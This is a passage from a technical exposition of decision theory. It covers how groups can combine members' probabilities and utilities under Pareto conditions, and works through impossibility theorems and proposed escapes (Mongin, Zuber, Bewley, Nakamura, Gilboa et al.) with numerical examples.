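The compromise depends on who holds which belief with which taste. If Tom and Mary exchanged tastes, Tom would become a copy of Dick and Mary a copy of Jane. The group would have the same probabilities and utilities as before, but only Dick's view and Jane's view would satisfy weak Pareto. If Mary left instead, Dick and Jane could not both have a positive weight. The remaining three could average the beliefs of Jane and Tom, who share a taste, or the tastes of Dick and Tom, who share a belief, but the first option would give Dick no weight and the second would give Jane none.

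Mongin's 1995 article includes an example of the same kind to show that non-dictatorial solutions can exist when utilities and probabilities are dependent. Mongin heard only later of Goodman's thesis, which already contained such cases.

### How special such groups are

With one event and three prizes, a compromise can remain possible after small changes of opinion. Suppose Tom raises his probability for E from 0.1 to 0.15. Equal weights no longer work, but weights of 3/14 each for Dick and Jane and 4/14 each for Tom and Mary do. The group then gives E a probability of 3/14, or about 0.214, and still values r at 0.25.

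Larger problems leave the group less room to avoid the collapse, because they impose more equations on its weights. The group's values form a table with a row for each outcome and a column for each state, and the rows must be multiples of one another. Suppose there are S states and X outcomes, and one outcome has utility 0 for everyone, so its row is all zeros. Given one of the other rows, each of the remaining X − 2 rows has to satisfy S − 1 equations, which makes (S − 1)(X − 2) in total. To satisfy them, a group of n members can adjust n − 1 weights, since the weights add up to 1.

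- With two outcomes there are no equations. If everyone prefers the same outcome, any weights work.
- With two states and three outcomes there is one equation. Two people have one free weight, and the only solutions are the two dictators. Three people have two free weights, which is why the compromises between Dick, Jane and Sally formed a curve.
- With three states and four outcomes there are four equations, so a group of four will usually find no compromise.
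- With ten states and ten outcomes there are 72.

Counting the equations is only a guide. The weights that solve them may be negative, as can happen with three people who fall in the same order whether ranked by belief or by taste. But if every belief in the group occurs with every taste, all the equations can be solved, however many there are.

A group also can't meet Mongin's independence conditions if it has too many members for the number of states or outcomes. For example, a committee of five that considers three states and four outcomes meets neither condition. The proof that it must have a dictator therefore doesn't apply, but this doesn't guarantee that a compromise exists. Size helps a group less in Savage's framework, where there are infinitely many states and any finite number of people can have independent beliefs.

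### Letting the group's utility vary with the state

A group can maximise a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities, with any non-negative weights, if its utility may depend on the state. Mongin proves that, under semi-strong Pareto, the group's values in each state must be a weighted sum of the members' values in that state, with the same non-negative weights in every state.

For example, the garden committee with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 got a value of 0.56 for flowers in a dry summer. This could be a probability of 0.5 times a utility of 1.12, or a probability of 0.8 times a utility of 0.70. We can split its other values the same way.

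| If the committee's probability of a dry summer is | Flowers, dry | Vegetables, dry | Flowers, wet | Vegetables, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.50 |

Both rows lead to the same choices between all acts, and so does a row for any other probability between 0 and 1. So the committee's preferences don't determine its probabilities for the weather. Mongin calls the solution mathematically trivial and doesn't accept it, because a theory that lets a person's probabilities be almost anything is barely Bayesian.

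Decision analysts who want a method for making choices can accept this. They can even derive the weighted sum without assuming the Pareto principle or that the group itself maximises SEU. Each member maximises SEU and works out an expected utility for every available act. The group then treats these numbers as attributes of the act, much as a car buyer treats price and safety. The main assumption is utility independence, a condition from the theory of choices with several attributes. It requires, roughly, that the group's attitude to gambles on one member's expected utility not depend on the other members' expected utilities. It follows that the group values each act at a weighted average of its members' expected utilities, and so respects their shared preferences without having to assume that it does.

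*Foundations for Group Decision Analysis* extends this approach to members who frame the decision in terms of different events and consequences. The group must still choose the weights by comparing the members' interests and considering their relative power. A group that works this way has no dictator, but it has no single probability either, as the garden committee's bets on flowers and on vegetables showed.

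### Asking people to imagine other probabilities

In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed a way to identify a person's probabilities even if her utility varies with the state. They add a second set of preferences, the choices she would make if her probabilities were some given list q. Her actual choices reveal the products of her own probabilities and her utilities, up to a common scale, and her hypothetical choices reveal the products of q and the same utilities. Dividing the first products by the second removes the utilities.

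For both Ada and Cleo, who choose alike in the garden, the product of probability and utility for flowers is 0.8 in a dry summer and 0.2 in a wet one. Their answers differ when we ask them to imagine that the two summers are equally likely. Ada values flowers at 1 in either summer, so her products become 0.5 and 0.5, and she would now accept a smaller chance of flowers in a dry summer in return for an equal increase in a wet one. Cleo already thinks the two summers equally likely, so her products stay at 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing Ada's actual products by her hypothetical ones gives 1.6 and 0.4, and multiplying these ratios by the imagined probabilities gives her own beliefs, 0.8 and 0.2. Cleo's ratios are both 1, so her beliefs are the imagined probabilities, 0.5 and 0.5.

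The method assumes that a person ranks lotteries within each state in the same way whether she uses her own probabilities or the imagined ones. It also assumes that she can make sense of preferences based on someone else's beliefs, which Mongin doubts everyone can do. The economist Jacques Drèze objected that the method relies on what people say, whereas economists should infer beliefs from their choices. Mongin uses the method anyway, because he thinks the alternatives either determine the probabilities only partly, raise the same difficulty or depart further from standard Bayesian assumptions.

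### How the dictators return

Mongin then asks what happens if the group respects shared preferences of both kinds, actual and hypothetical. Everyone, including the group, imagines the same probabilities q. Let vᵢ(s, x) be member i's utility for outcome x in state s, and set everyone's utility for one outcome at 0 in every state. The actual preferences give

p₀(s)v₀(s, x) = a₁p₁(s)v₁(s, x) + … + aₙpₙ(s)vₙ(s, x).

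In the hypothetical preferences q(s) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

v₀(s, x) = b₁v₁(s, x) + … + bₙvₙ(s, x),

where the b's are a second list of weights. Putting the second equation into the first gives

(b₁p₀(s) − a₁p₁(s))v₁(s, x) + … + (bₙp₀(s) − aₙpₙ(s))vₙ(s, x) = 0.

If the members' tastes in state s are affinely independent, every bracket must be 0, so bᵢp₀(s) = aᵢpᵢ(s) for each member. Suppose an event is made up of several such states, and a member's two weights are both nonzero. The group's probabilities are then the same multiple of that member's throughout the event, so the group must agree with the member about the relative chances of the states in it. Mongin calls this member a probability dictator on the event.

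He restricts the result to events because people's tastes may be independent in some states and not in others. For example, in good weather an adventurous holidaymaker cares only about the choice between rock climbing and canoeing, while a quiet one cares only about the choice between a picnic and a swim. In bad weather neither cares which of the four they do, so the theorem applies only to good weather.

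A dictator on one event can become a dictator everywhere. Suppose no member rules out any state in the event and no two members agree about the relative chances of the states within it. Then only one member can have a nonzero weight. Because the weights are the same in all states, the group must copy that member's preferences in every state. For example, if Ada and Ben distinguish hot dry summers from mild dry ones, have different tastes in both, and disagree about which is likelier, the committee must copy one of them for wet summers too.

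A compromise is possible if their tastes differ in only one state. Suppose Ada and Ben have the same tastes as before if the summer is dry, but both value flowers and vegetables at 1 if it is wet. The committee can give a dry summer the average probability, 0.6, value flowers at 5/6 and vegetables at 2/3 if it is dry, and value both at 1 if it is wet. Its values for actual choices are then an equal-weight average of Ada's and Ben's. For hypothetical choices, Ada's values get weight 2/3 and Ben's get 1/3. All the weights are positive, so the committee respects both kinds of shared preference, even though a corollary that Mongin draws for two people would exclude this case. The corollary requires the group to adopt one member's probability for any state in which tastes differ.

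Mongin also proves a counterpart about tastes. Suppose that within some event, neither the members' tastes nor the group's depend on the state, and the members' beliefs about the states in that event are linearly independent. Then the group must have one member's tastes throughout the event. He points out that as the event gets smaller, it becomes more plausible that tastes are constant within it, but harder for the members' beliefs to be linearly independent.

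With three or more people, dependent tastes again allow real compromises. Mongin's numerical example has three states and three prizes. Each member rules out a different state and divides their probability equally between the other two, while the group gives each state probability 1/3. The utilities in the first state, which member 2 rules out, are as follows.

| | Prize 1 | Prize 2 | Prize 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
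| Member 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Group | 2 | 4 | 0 |

For hypothetical choices, each member has weight 1, and the group's row is the sum of the three members' rows. For actual choices, the weights are 4/3, 2 and 8/3. Member 2 contributes nothing because they give this state probability 0, so the group's values are 4/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 for the first prize and 8/3 × 1/2 = 4/3 for the second. These are 1/3 of 2 and of 4, as they should be. The other two states work in the same way. The group's probabilities and tastes differ from every member's. This is possible because member 2's utilities in this state are member 1's plus three times member 3's, and the utilities in the other states are related in similar ways.

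### Breaking unanimity slightly

All these conditions concern groups that never override a shared preference, even slightly. Nascimento replaces semi-strong Pareto with a weaker condition. If every member finds f at least as good as g, the group may value f below g by at most a fixed amount ε. He proves that a group satisfies this condition exactly when there is a weighted sum of the members' values, with non-negative weights plus a constant, that lies within ε/2 of the group's value for every act.

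One direction is easy to prove. Suppose the group's values are always within ε/2 of a weighted sum of the individuals' values, and everyone finds f at least as good as g. Then the weighted sum is at least as high for f as for g. The group's value for f is at most ε/2 below the sum for f, and its value for g is at most ε/2 above the sum for g, so it values g at most ε more than f.

For the other direction, we choose the weighted sum whose difference from the group's values varies least from act to act. Nascimento uses the minimax theorem, a standard result from game theory, to show that with finitely many states and prizes, this smallest variation equals the largest amount by which the group ever overrides its members. If the difference varies by ε in total, adding a suitable constant to the weighted sum puts the difference between −ε/2 and ε/2.

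We can apply this to Dick and Jane's household when it averages both their probabilities and their utilities. One act, f, gives r if E happens, and otherwise gives the best prize with a chance of about 0.042. Another, g, gives the worst prize if E happens, and otherwise gives r with a chance of about 0.534. Dick values both acts at about 0.048, and Jane values both at about 0.150. The household values f at 0.084 and g at 0.107, so it prefers g by 0.023 although both members are indifferent, which violates the Pareto principle. No pair of acts produces a larger violation, so averaging never breaks the principle by more than 2.3 per cent of the difference between the best and worst prizes. As the theorem implies, the household's values lie within half of this, about 0.0115, of a weighted sum of Dick's and Jane's values, with weights of 4/9 for Dick and 4/7 for Jane.

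With one event and three prizes, a group that averages its members' beliefs and tastes can never override their unanimous preference by more than twice the covariance between the two. For Dick and Jane with equal weights, the covariance is 0.015, which gives a limit of 0.03. If Jane valued r at 0.12, close to Dick's 0.1, the covariance would be 0.001 and the limit 0.002, which is lower than the 0.01 limit that the household could guarantee by keeping Dick's tastes. When tastes almost coincide, a group can therefore have a probability and a utility that belong to none of its members, and its departures from unanimity will rarely be noticeable.

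The size of ε is meaningful only relative to the group's utility scale. Multiplying a member's utilities by ten changes nothing, because the weights adjust, but multiplying the group's by ten also multiplies ε by ten. Nascimento therefore measures ε against the gap between two fixed options that the group ranks strictly, such as the best and worst prizes. We can then test the size of a gap with choices. Suppose the household prefers g to f by 0.023 on this scale. The preference disappears if we replace f with a lottery that gives the best prize with a chance of just over 2 per cent and f otherwise, and replace g with one that gives the worst prize with the same chance and g otherwise. Treating such gaps as the strength of a preference is a further step, which Nascimento notes is controversial.

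A small ε doesn't guarantee that every member has influence. With a weight of 0.99 for Dick and 0.01 for Jane, the covariance is only about 0.0006, because the household almost copies Dick. Exact strong Pareto forbids copying him, but the corresponding approximate condition does not. If the household adopts Dick's preferences exactly, its values differ by at most ε from a sum that gives Dick weight 1 and Jane weight ε. The household therefore satisfies the approximate condition for every ε above 0, even though Jane's opinions have no effect on what it does.

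## Does the group escape if it need not maximise expected utility?

A group that maximises a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities respects every preference they share, but it usually lacks a single probability and utility. For example, the garden committee, with weights of 0.6 for Ada and 0.4 for Ben, valued flowers at 0.80 and vegetables at 0.70. It valued the meadow mix at 0.86, even though the mix always yields one or the other.

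The committee's ranking is complete and transitive, and mixing two acts with the same third act never changes how they rank. But it violates *statewise dominance*, also called monotonicity, which requires a group to rank f at least as high as g if it finds what f gives at least as good as what g gives in every state. Flowers for certain give the same outcome as the meadow mix if the summer is dry and one the committee ranks higher if the summer is wet, yet the committee prefers the mix.

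### Complete rankings that break the formula

In Savage's framework, two axioms together have much of the effect of statewise dominance. If a group prefers flowers to vegetables, P3 requires it to prefer them given any event it does not think impossible. P4 requires that the group's choice of which event to bet on not depend on the prize.

The committee breaks both. It prefers flowers to vegetables overall, but prefers vegetables if the summer is wet (0.30 against 0.24). If the prize is flowers, it would rather bet on a dry summer than on an event to which everyone gives probability 0.6 (0.56 against 0.48), but if the prize is vegetables, it would rather bet on that event (0.42 against 0.40).

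Chambers and Hayashi (2006) argue in *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* that each axiom on its own clashes with strong Pareto when SEU maximisers have different beliefs, so a group can't solve the problem by giving up only one of them. They also prove a theorem about groups that satisfy Pareto indifference and let their utility vary with the state, which corresponds to Mongin's solution in the framework with lotteries.

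Perhaps the group could keep statewise dominance and give up Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that states in which two acts give the same outcome not affect how the acts rank. *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber 2015) drops this requirement and lets the members and the group have any preferences that meet three conditions.

- The ranking is complete, transitive and continuous.
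- Statewise dominance holds, and an improvement in one state makes an act strictly better if no other state gets worse.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change how they rank. Acts whose results depend on the state need not obey this rule.

These conditions allow for many kinds of caution, such as valuing an act at its lowest expected utility across a set of probabilities. Zuber also assumes affinely independent tastes and strong Pareto. He proves that the group can meet all these conditions only if every member maximises SEU with the same probabilities. So dropping the expected utility formula doesn't remove the impossibility for members with different beliefs, and members who share beliefs but don't maximise SEU now face an impossibility too.

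For example, suppose Ada and Ben have separate plots, and each cares only about the extra kilograms from their own. Both think the probability of a dry summer could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and each values a plan at the lowest expected harvest it gives them over that range. One plan gives Ada an extra kilogram if the summer is dry and Ben an extra kilogram if it is wet. Each values it at 0.4, so both prefer a second plan that gives each of them 0.45 extra kilograms for certain. But the first plan yields one extra kilogram in total whether the summer is dry or wet, and the second yields only 0.9. A group that counts their kilograms equally must therefore prefer the first plan by statewise dominance and the second by strong Pareto.

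Zuber's proof solves a set of functional equations, but a shorter argument gives the main idea for two members. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's utility for a lottery is a weighted sum of Ada's and Ben's utilities. We can rescale theirs so that both weights are 1, and shift the zero points so that small gains and losses are possible for each of them separately. Let x list Ada's utilities in the different states and let y list Ben's. Let A(x) be the constant utility that Ada finds exactly as good as x, and define B(y) for Ben and G for the group in the same way. Statewise dominance ensures that the group's value depends only on its total utility in each state, x + y. If we replace x by the constant A(x) and y by the constant B(y), neither member minds, so by Pareto indifference

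G(x + y) = A(x) + B(y).

Setting y to 0 gives G(x) = A(x), and setting x to 0 gives G(y) = B(y). So G, A and B are the same function, and G(x + y) = G(x) + G(y). An additive function that rises whenever any entry rises is a weighted sum of the entries with positive weights. The weights add up to 1, because a constant list is worth that constant, so they are probabilities that Ada, Ben and the group all share.

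Some of the ways out that work for SEU maximisers, such as letting the group's utility vary with the state, fail for cautious members. Zuber notes that weak Pareto would let the group copy one member, and that cautious members can combine their beliefs if they all rank lotteries in the same way. A group could also abandon statewise dominance, as some economists have proposed in order to give people fair chances, but it may then change its mind about a plan once the uncertainty begins to resolve.

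### Weakening unanimity and dominance together

Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, see no reason to decide in advance which principle should give way. Their group must prefer f, or be indifferent, only if every member finds f at least as good as g and the group also finds what f gives at least as good in every state. The members maximise SEU, and the group's ranking is complete, transitive and continuous and obeys the mixing rule for all acts. With some technical assumptions about best and worst lotteries, the group must value an act at

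γ × (a weighted average of the members' SEUs) + (1 − γ) × (the group's own SEU),

where γ is a number from 0 to 1. If γ is above 0, the group's own utility is the same weighted average of the members' utilities. Its own probability can be anything.

The group then compromises between the two principles. In one example, a father can pay for a three-year degree for each of his two children, or for eight years of study for whichever child does better in the next test. Each child thinks they have a 1/3 chance of doing better, and so expects 8/3 years of study from the test plan. Both prefer the three-year degrees. But the test plan gives an average of four years per child whoever wins. If the father weights the children equally and puts weight γ on their own expectations, he values the test plan at γ × 8/3 + (1 − γ) × 4. This is below 3, the value of the degree plan, only if γ is above 3/4.

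In the other example, two men want to fight a duel. Winning is worth 1 to each man, losing −5 and no duel 0. Each thinks he will win with probability 0.85, so each expects 0.1 from the duel, although their average utility will be −2 whoever wins. A group that gives the men equal weight forbids the duel if γ is below 20/21. So for any γ between 3/4 and 20/21, the group forbids the duel and pays for both degrees.

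Ceron and Vergopoulos regard this flexibility as an advantage. But such a group breaks both principles. It overrules the duellists' shared preference, and it picks the plan that gives less total education whatever the test result. If the members' tastes are affinely independent, the group can satisfy semi-strong Pareto in full only if γ is 1 or its probability matches that of every member with influence. It can satisfy statewise dominance in full only if γ is 0 or those members share a probability.

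### Groups that leave some acts unranked

All these groups rank every pair of acts. The economist Truman Bewley proposed a model of people who don't. A person with *Bewley preferences* has one utility but a set of probabilities, and finds f at least as good as g only if f's expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. Suppose Dick thinks any probability from 0.1 to 0.3 is plausible for event E. He prefers a bet on E to a lottery that gives the same prize with chance 0.05, and prefers a lottery with chance 0.4 to the bet. If the lottery's chance is 0.2, he can't rank the two. This is different from indifference, because he still couldn't rank them if the lottery's chance were slightly higher.

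A group generally cannot respect everyone by adopting all its members' probabilities. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) assume that the members and the group have Bewley preferences and that the members' utilities are affinely independent. They prove that the group then satisfies semi-strong Pareto exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights, and its set of probabilities lies inside the set of every member with a positive weight.

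For example, if Dick's range for E is 0.1 to 0.3 and Jane's is 0.25 to 0.5, a group that gives weight to both must choose its probabilities from the overlap, 0.25 to 0.3. If Jane's range is 0.4 to 0.5 instead, the ranges don't overlap, and the group must ignore either Dick's tastes or Jane's.

The reason is that the members sometimes agree on a choice that matters to only one of them. Dick values the middle prize r at 0.1, so he is indifferent between r and a lottery, L, that gives the best prize with chance 0.1. Jane values r at 0.4 and L at 0.1. Suppose one act gives r if E happens and L otherwise, while another gives r with chance 0.22 and L otherwise, whether or not E happens. Dick is indifferent between these acts. Jane, whose range of probabilities for E starts at 0.25, prefers the first, so the group must find it at least as good. If the group's set of probabilities for E included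 0.2 and Jane had a positive weight, the group couldn't do so, because the first act is worse under that probability.

The converse holds for the same reason as in Harsanyi's theorem, applied to each probability in the group's set in turn.

The overlap condition makes the group more decisive than its members. Dick can't compare the bet on E with a lottery whose chance lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and Jane can't if the chance lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The group can leave the comparison open only between 0.25 and 0.3. If Dick and Jane instead have single probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, there is no overlap. So letting the group leave acts unranked doesn't help members who maximise SEU. It can help only if the members are unsure themselves and their ranges overlap.

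### Degrees of plausibility

Bewley's model treats each probability as either plausible or not, but a person might find some probabilities more plausible than others. Kensei Nakamura, in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, examines preferences in which each probability p has a number c(p), which is never negative and is 0 for the most plausible ones. The person finds f at least as good as g if

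(expected utility of f under p) + c(p) ≥ (expected utility of g under p)

for every p. So c(p) is the largest expected loss that she will tolerate under p, and a less plausible probability has a larger tolerance. If c takes only the values 0 and infinity, this reduces to Bewley's model.

Nakamura assumes that c is convex, that utilities are unbounded and that each member has a pair of outcomes that matters only to them. Semi-strong Pareto then requires the group's utility to be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with weights aᵢ that are not negative, and its tolerances to satisfy

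c₀(p) ≥ aᵢcᵢ(p)

for every member i and every p. The group must have at least one most plausible probability, where c₀ is 0. Every member with a positive weight must then have tolerance 0 there too. In other words, these members must share a probability that each of them finds most plausible.

Suppose Dick's tolerance is 10(p − 0.3)² and Jane's is 10(p − 0.31)². Their most plausible probabilities are 0.3 and 0.31, and their tolerances are almost identical. But no probability has tolerance 0 for both, so the group must ignore either Dick or Jane.

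To see why, suppose the group gives Jane some weight and treats 0.3 as the most plausible probability of E. Jane considers a bet that affects only her, raising her utility by 0.139 if E happens and lowering it by 0.061 otherwise. If E has probability p, her expected loss is 0.061 − 0.2p. This never exceeds her tolerance, so she finds the bet at least as good as nothing. Since Dick is indifferent, the group should accept it. But at 0.3 Jane's expected loss is 0.001, and the group tolerates no loss at that probability, so it rejects the bet.

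The proof finds such a bet with a hyperplane, which for a single event is a straight line. Jane's tolerance plotted against p is a curve that bends upwards. The group's tolerance at 0.3 is 0, which lies below the curve, so we can draw a straight line that stays on or below the curve everywhere but is above 0 at 0.3. In the example, this line is the tangent to the curve at 0.3. The expected loss from any bet is a straight line in p, so we can choose a bet whose expected loss is this line. Jane then accepts the bet and the group can't. Such a line exists however close the two most plausible probabilities are, though the bet becomes very small as they get closer.

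Two weaker conditions suffice for this result. The group must rank lotteries as its members do when they agree, and it must respect each member's preferences between acts that concern only that member. Nakamura calls the second condition "liberalism" and gives the colour of one's shirt as an example. Restricting the Pareto principle to people's private affairs is therefore not enough on its own to avoid the result.

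Graded plausibility can also make preferences intransitive, which is usually considered irrational. Jane would accept the bet above and then accept it again, but she wouldn't accept both at once, because the combined expected loss under 0.3 is 0.002 and her tolerance there is 0.001. Nakamura defends such preferences for groups because they reflect graded doubts, but notes that anyone who insists on transitivity must use Bewley's model for the group. The group's probabilities must then all be ones that every member with weight finds most plausible.

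### Respecting members who have no preference

The Pareto conditions ignore a member who can't compare two acts. Leo Kurata and Nakamura propose a converse condition, *Pareto\**, in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*. If no member finds f at least as good as g, then the group must not either. When the members and the group have complete rankings, this is the same as weak Pareto. For Bewley preferences, it has the opposite effect to the Pareto conditions, because the group's set must contain the set of every member with a positive weight.

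The condition is even more restrictive than semi-strong Pareto. If the members' tastes are affinely independent, two members can both have weight only if each has a single probability and the two are the same. Otherwise the group must adopt one member's tastes, even if all members have the same set of probabilities.

In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which gives both of them utility 0. The reform gives the first politician 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives the second −70 in A and 30 in B. Both think the probability of A could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. If it is 0.8, the first politician expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, and if it is 0.2, the second expects 10. So neither finds the status quo at least as good as the reform, and by Pareto\* the group must not find it so either. But if the group averages their utilities, the reform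 gives −20 in both states, so the status quo is better whatever the group believes. For other weights, other acts lead to the same conflict.

This is a weak case for Pareto\*, since the politicians hold back for opposite reasons, a form of spurious unanimity. Kurata and Nakamura therefore restrict the condition to pairs of acts on whose outcomes all the members have the same tastes, as Danan and colleagues had done for semi-strong Pareto. Both restricted conditions let the group give weight to everyone's tastes, provided that all members strictly prefer some outcome to some other, but they constrain the group's beliefs differently. The common-taste version of Pareto limits the group to averages of its members' probabilities. The common-taste version of Pareto\* requires that, whichever plausible probability we pick from each member, the group's set contains some weighted average of those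 we picked.

For Dick, whose range is 0.1 to 0.3, and Jane, the conditions have these consequences if both are to have weight.

| Condition on the group | Jane's range is 0.25 to 0.5 | Jane's range is 0.4 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-strong Pareto | Set lies within 0.25 to 0.3 | Impossible |
| Pareto\* | Impossible | Impossible |
| Common-taste Pareto | Set lies within 0.1 to 0.5 | Set lies within 0.1 to 0.5 |
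| Common-taste Pareto\* | Set contains all of 0.25 to 0.3 | Set contains some probability from 0.3 to 0.4 |

In the right-hand column, common-taste Pareto allows the group to adopt 0.5 as its only probability for E. The group would then prefer a bet on E to a lottery with chance 0.45, although Dick prefers the lottery and Jane is undecided. Common-taste Pareto\* rules out that preference. The two conditions together still allow the group to adopt a single probability of 0.35 and maximise SEU. They don't allow this in the left-hand column, because Dick and Jane share doubts that the group must also have.

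Nakamura doubts that the same restriction can let groups with graded plausibility avoid a dictator. Tolerances are in units of utility, so doubling a person's utilities also doubles their tolerances. We can therefore compare two people's tolerances only after choosing a pair of outcomes and using the difference in utility between them as the unit. The group's beliefs would then depend on which pair we chose. He leaves open whether some other reasonable restriction would work.

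The trouble with Pareto\* comes from people's beliefs, and it doesn't arise if all the chances are known and people are unsure only of their tastes. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura 2026), each member has a set of utilities and prefers one lottery to another only if all the utilities in that set agree. For any choice of one utility from each member's set, Pareto\* then requires the group's set to contain some weighted sum of the chosen utilities, and nobody has to be a dictator.

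### Sets of utilities as well as probabilities

A group with Bewley preferences is unsure only about the facts, since it has a single utility. Isaac Levi allowed groups to suspend judgement about values too. On his rule, a group in doubt has a convex set of probabilities and a separate convex set of utilities. It may choose an act if, for some probability in the first set and some utility in the second, no available act has higher expected utility.

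This rule breaks weak Pareto when Dick and Jane have their original single probabilities. Both prefer F to G, but the group must also consider the averages of their probabilities and utilities. G has the higher expected utility on those averages, so the group may choose it. Using only Dick's and Jane's own probabilities and utilities doesn't avoid the problem, because G also has the higher expected utility when Dick's probability is combined with Jane's utility.

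Levi kept the rule and gave up weak Pareto for people who disagree about both facts and values. One can defend this on the same grounds as separate aggregation. If the group takes both Dick's opinion about E and Jane's liking for r seriously, it seems arbitrary not to consider them together just because no member holds both. The objection is that the group may then choose an act that every member thinks worse than an alternative, because of a view that no member holds.

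Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish prefer to keep each probability attached to its utility. The group has a set of *probability–utility pairs*, and prefers f to g only if f has higher expected utility under every pair. For Dick and Jane, the set contains only their own two pairs, so the group prefers F to G. The group satisfies all the Pareto conditions automatically and has no dictator.

In their 1995 article, the three proved that a wide class of incomplete preferences can be represented by a set of probability-utility pairs, although the utilities in some pairs may have to vary slightly with the state. So this escape works whatever the members believe and want.

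### What an incomplete preference costs

A committee with Ada's and Ben's pairs prefers the meadow mix to the kitchen mix, but can't rank flowers against vegetables. It has a preference only where its members agree, so it satisfies the Pareto conditions without settling any of their disagreements. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) similarly notes that the "belief-neutral" criterion of Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong leaves many policies unranked, because it favours a policy only if it is better under every weighted average of people's beliefs.

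If the committee fills all the gaps with an SEU ranking, the two-person theorem applies again, and the committee must copy Ada's ranking or Ben's. Zuber's theorem rules out a much wider class of complete rankings for a committee that satisfies strong Pareto.

Some complete rankings satisfy weak Pareto without a dictator. For example, the committee could value each act at the lower of Ada's and Ben's expected utilities. The meadow mix would be worth 0.8, and flowers and vegetables 0.5 each. But the meadow mix always yields either flowers or vegetables, so ranking it above both violates statewise dominance. The ranking also depends on comparing Ada's utility scale with Ben's, and their preferences provide no basis for that comparison.

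The group can also relax unanimity and value each act at its lowest expected utility across the group's set of probabilities. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) gives two equivalent Pareto-type conditions for groups that do this. Under either, the group's utility is a weighted average of its members' utilities, and each probability in its set is a weighted average of their probabilities. Such a group can rank every pair of acts without a dictator, but it no longer respects every shared preference.

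A committee that leaves the gaps open can also go wrong over several choices. Suppose it has flower seeds and someone offers vegetables in exchange. It has no preference, so it may accept. Someone then offers to swap the vegetables for a packet that gives flowers with chance 0.95 and bare soil otherwise. Ada values this packet at 0.95 and the vegetables at 0.5, while Ben values them at 0.475 and 1, so again the committee has no preference and may accept. Both members think this packet is worse than the flowers the committee started with.

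Bewley suggested that people keep what they have unless they prefer the alternative. A committee that follows this rule would refuse both swaps. But it would also keep vegetables if it had started with them, so what it sows would depend on which seeds it had first.

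## Should agreement count when people agree for opposite reasons?

A group can keep one probability, one utility and a complete ranking without having a dictator if it may ignore some of the preferences its members share. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, used the two duellists to show why a group might want to ignore a shared preference. Each man is at least 85 per cent sure that he will win, so both prefer to fight, and weak Pareto requires the group to prefer the duel too. But each would lose five times as much from defeat as he would gain from victory, so he wants the duel only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. The two men's chances add up to 1, so no probability they shared could make both want to fight.

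Mongin had made the general objection in 1997. He argues that a planner needs reasons for ranking one option above another, and that the bare fact that people prefer it isn't a reason. Under the Pareto principle, the planner can draw only on people's preferences and their reasons for them. If their reasons conflict, the planner has no way to choose between them, and so has no reason to adopt or reject the shared preference.

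Mongin imagines a small, poor country that could get a free bridge to a rich neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to let in so many foreign goods that the old way of life will disappear, which they would welcome. The others expect only a little more trade, which would make life easier for the poor and leave the old way of life intact. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks their agreement doesn't give a foreign donor a reason to build it.

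Agreement for opposite reasons is common. If two people rank two outcomes in opposite orders, and each thinks a different summer more likely, both will prefer the act that gives each of them their favourite in the summer they expect. That is why Ada and Ben both want the meadow mix. In Savage's framework, any difference between two people's probabilities is enough to make this possible, because there is then an event that one of them thinks more likely than not and the other thinks less likely than not. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) gives an example in which supporters and opponents of an amendment are both happy with a two-thirds rule, because each camp believes that more than two thirds of voters are on its side.

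### Counting only agreement about the chances

Gilboa and colleagues work in Savage's framework, where people who disagree about most events still agree about some. Their *restricted Pareto condition* covers only acts for which all members agree on the chance of every outcome. If every member is indifferent between two such acts, the group must be indifferent too. The condition doesn't apply to the duel, because the men disagree about who will win.

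They prove that a group that maximises SEU satisfies this condition exactly when

p₀ = v₁p₁ + … + vₙpₙ and u₀ = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ + b,

where the v's add up to 1 and b is a constant. A member's weight on beliefs can differ from their weight on tastes.

Suppose every member gives an event probability one half, and the group values two outcomes, x and y, differently. One act gives x if the event happens and y otherwise, and another does the reverse. Every member is indifferent between the acts, so the condition requires the group to be indifferent too. The group must therefore also give the event probability one half.

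Suppose every member thinks events A and B equally likely, but the group thinks A more likely. By Lyapunov's theorem, there is an event C whose probability, for each member and for the group, is halfway between the probability of A and the probability that B doesn't happen. A member who gives A and B probability p gives C half of p + (1 − p), which is one half. The group gives C more than one half, which we have just ruled out. So the group's probability for an event depends only on its members' probabilities for it. Because we can mix events in any proportion in this way, the dependence must be linear, which gives the weighted sum.

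The group therefore accepts any probability that all its members share. Acts based on events with shared probabilities work like lotteries with known chances, so by Harsanyi's theorem the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The condition avoids dictators because the group's values no longer have to be a weighted sum of its members' values for every act. The earlier proofs relied on acts that give an outcome in only one state, and the condition doesn't cover those acts when members disagree about the state's probability.

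The weights can be negative, as they can under Pareto indifference. One of the two rainfall forecasters thought all amounts equally likely, and the other thought larger amounts more likely. A group that gives them weights of 1.5 and −0.5 thinks smaller amounts more likely, which neither of them does. We can prevent this by also requiring the group to agree whenever all its members think one event at least as likely as another. Even with this requirement, one member can have all the weight and so be a dictator.

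We now return to Dick and Jane's choice between F and G, assuming they also agree about enough other events for the theorem to apply. The table shows how much better F is than G in each case.

| | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
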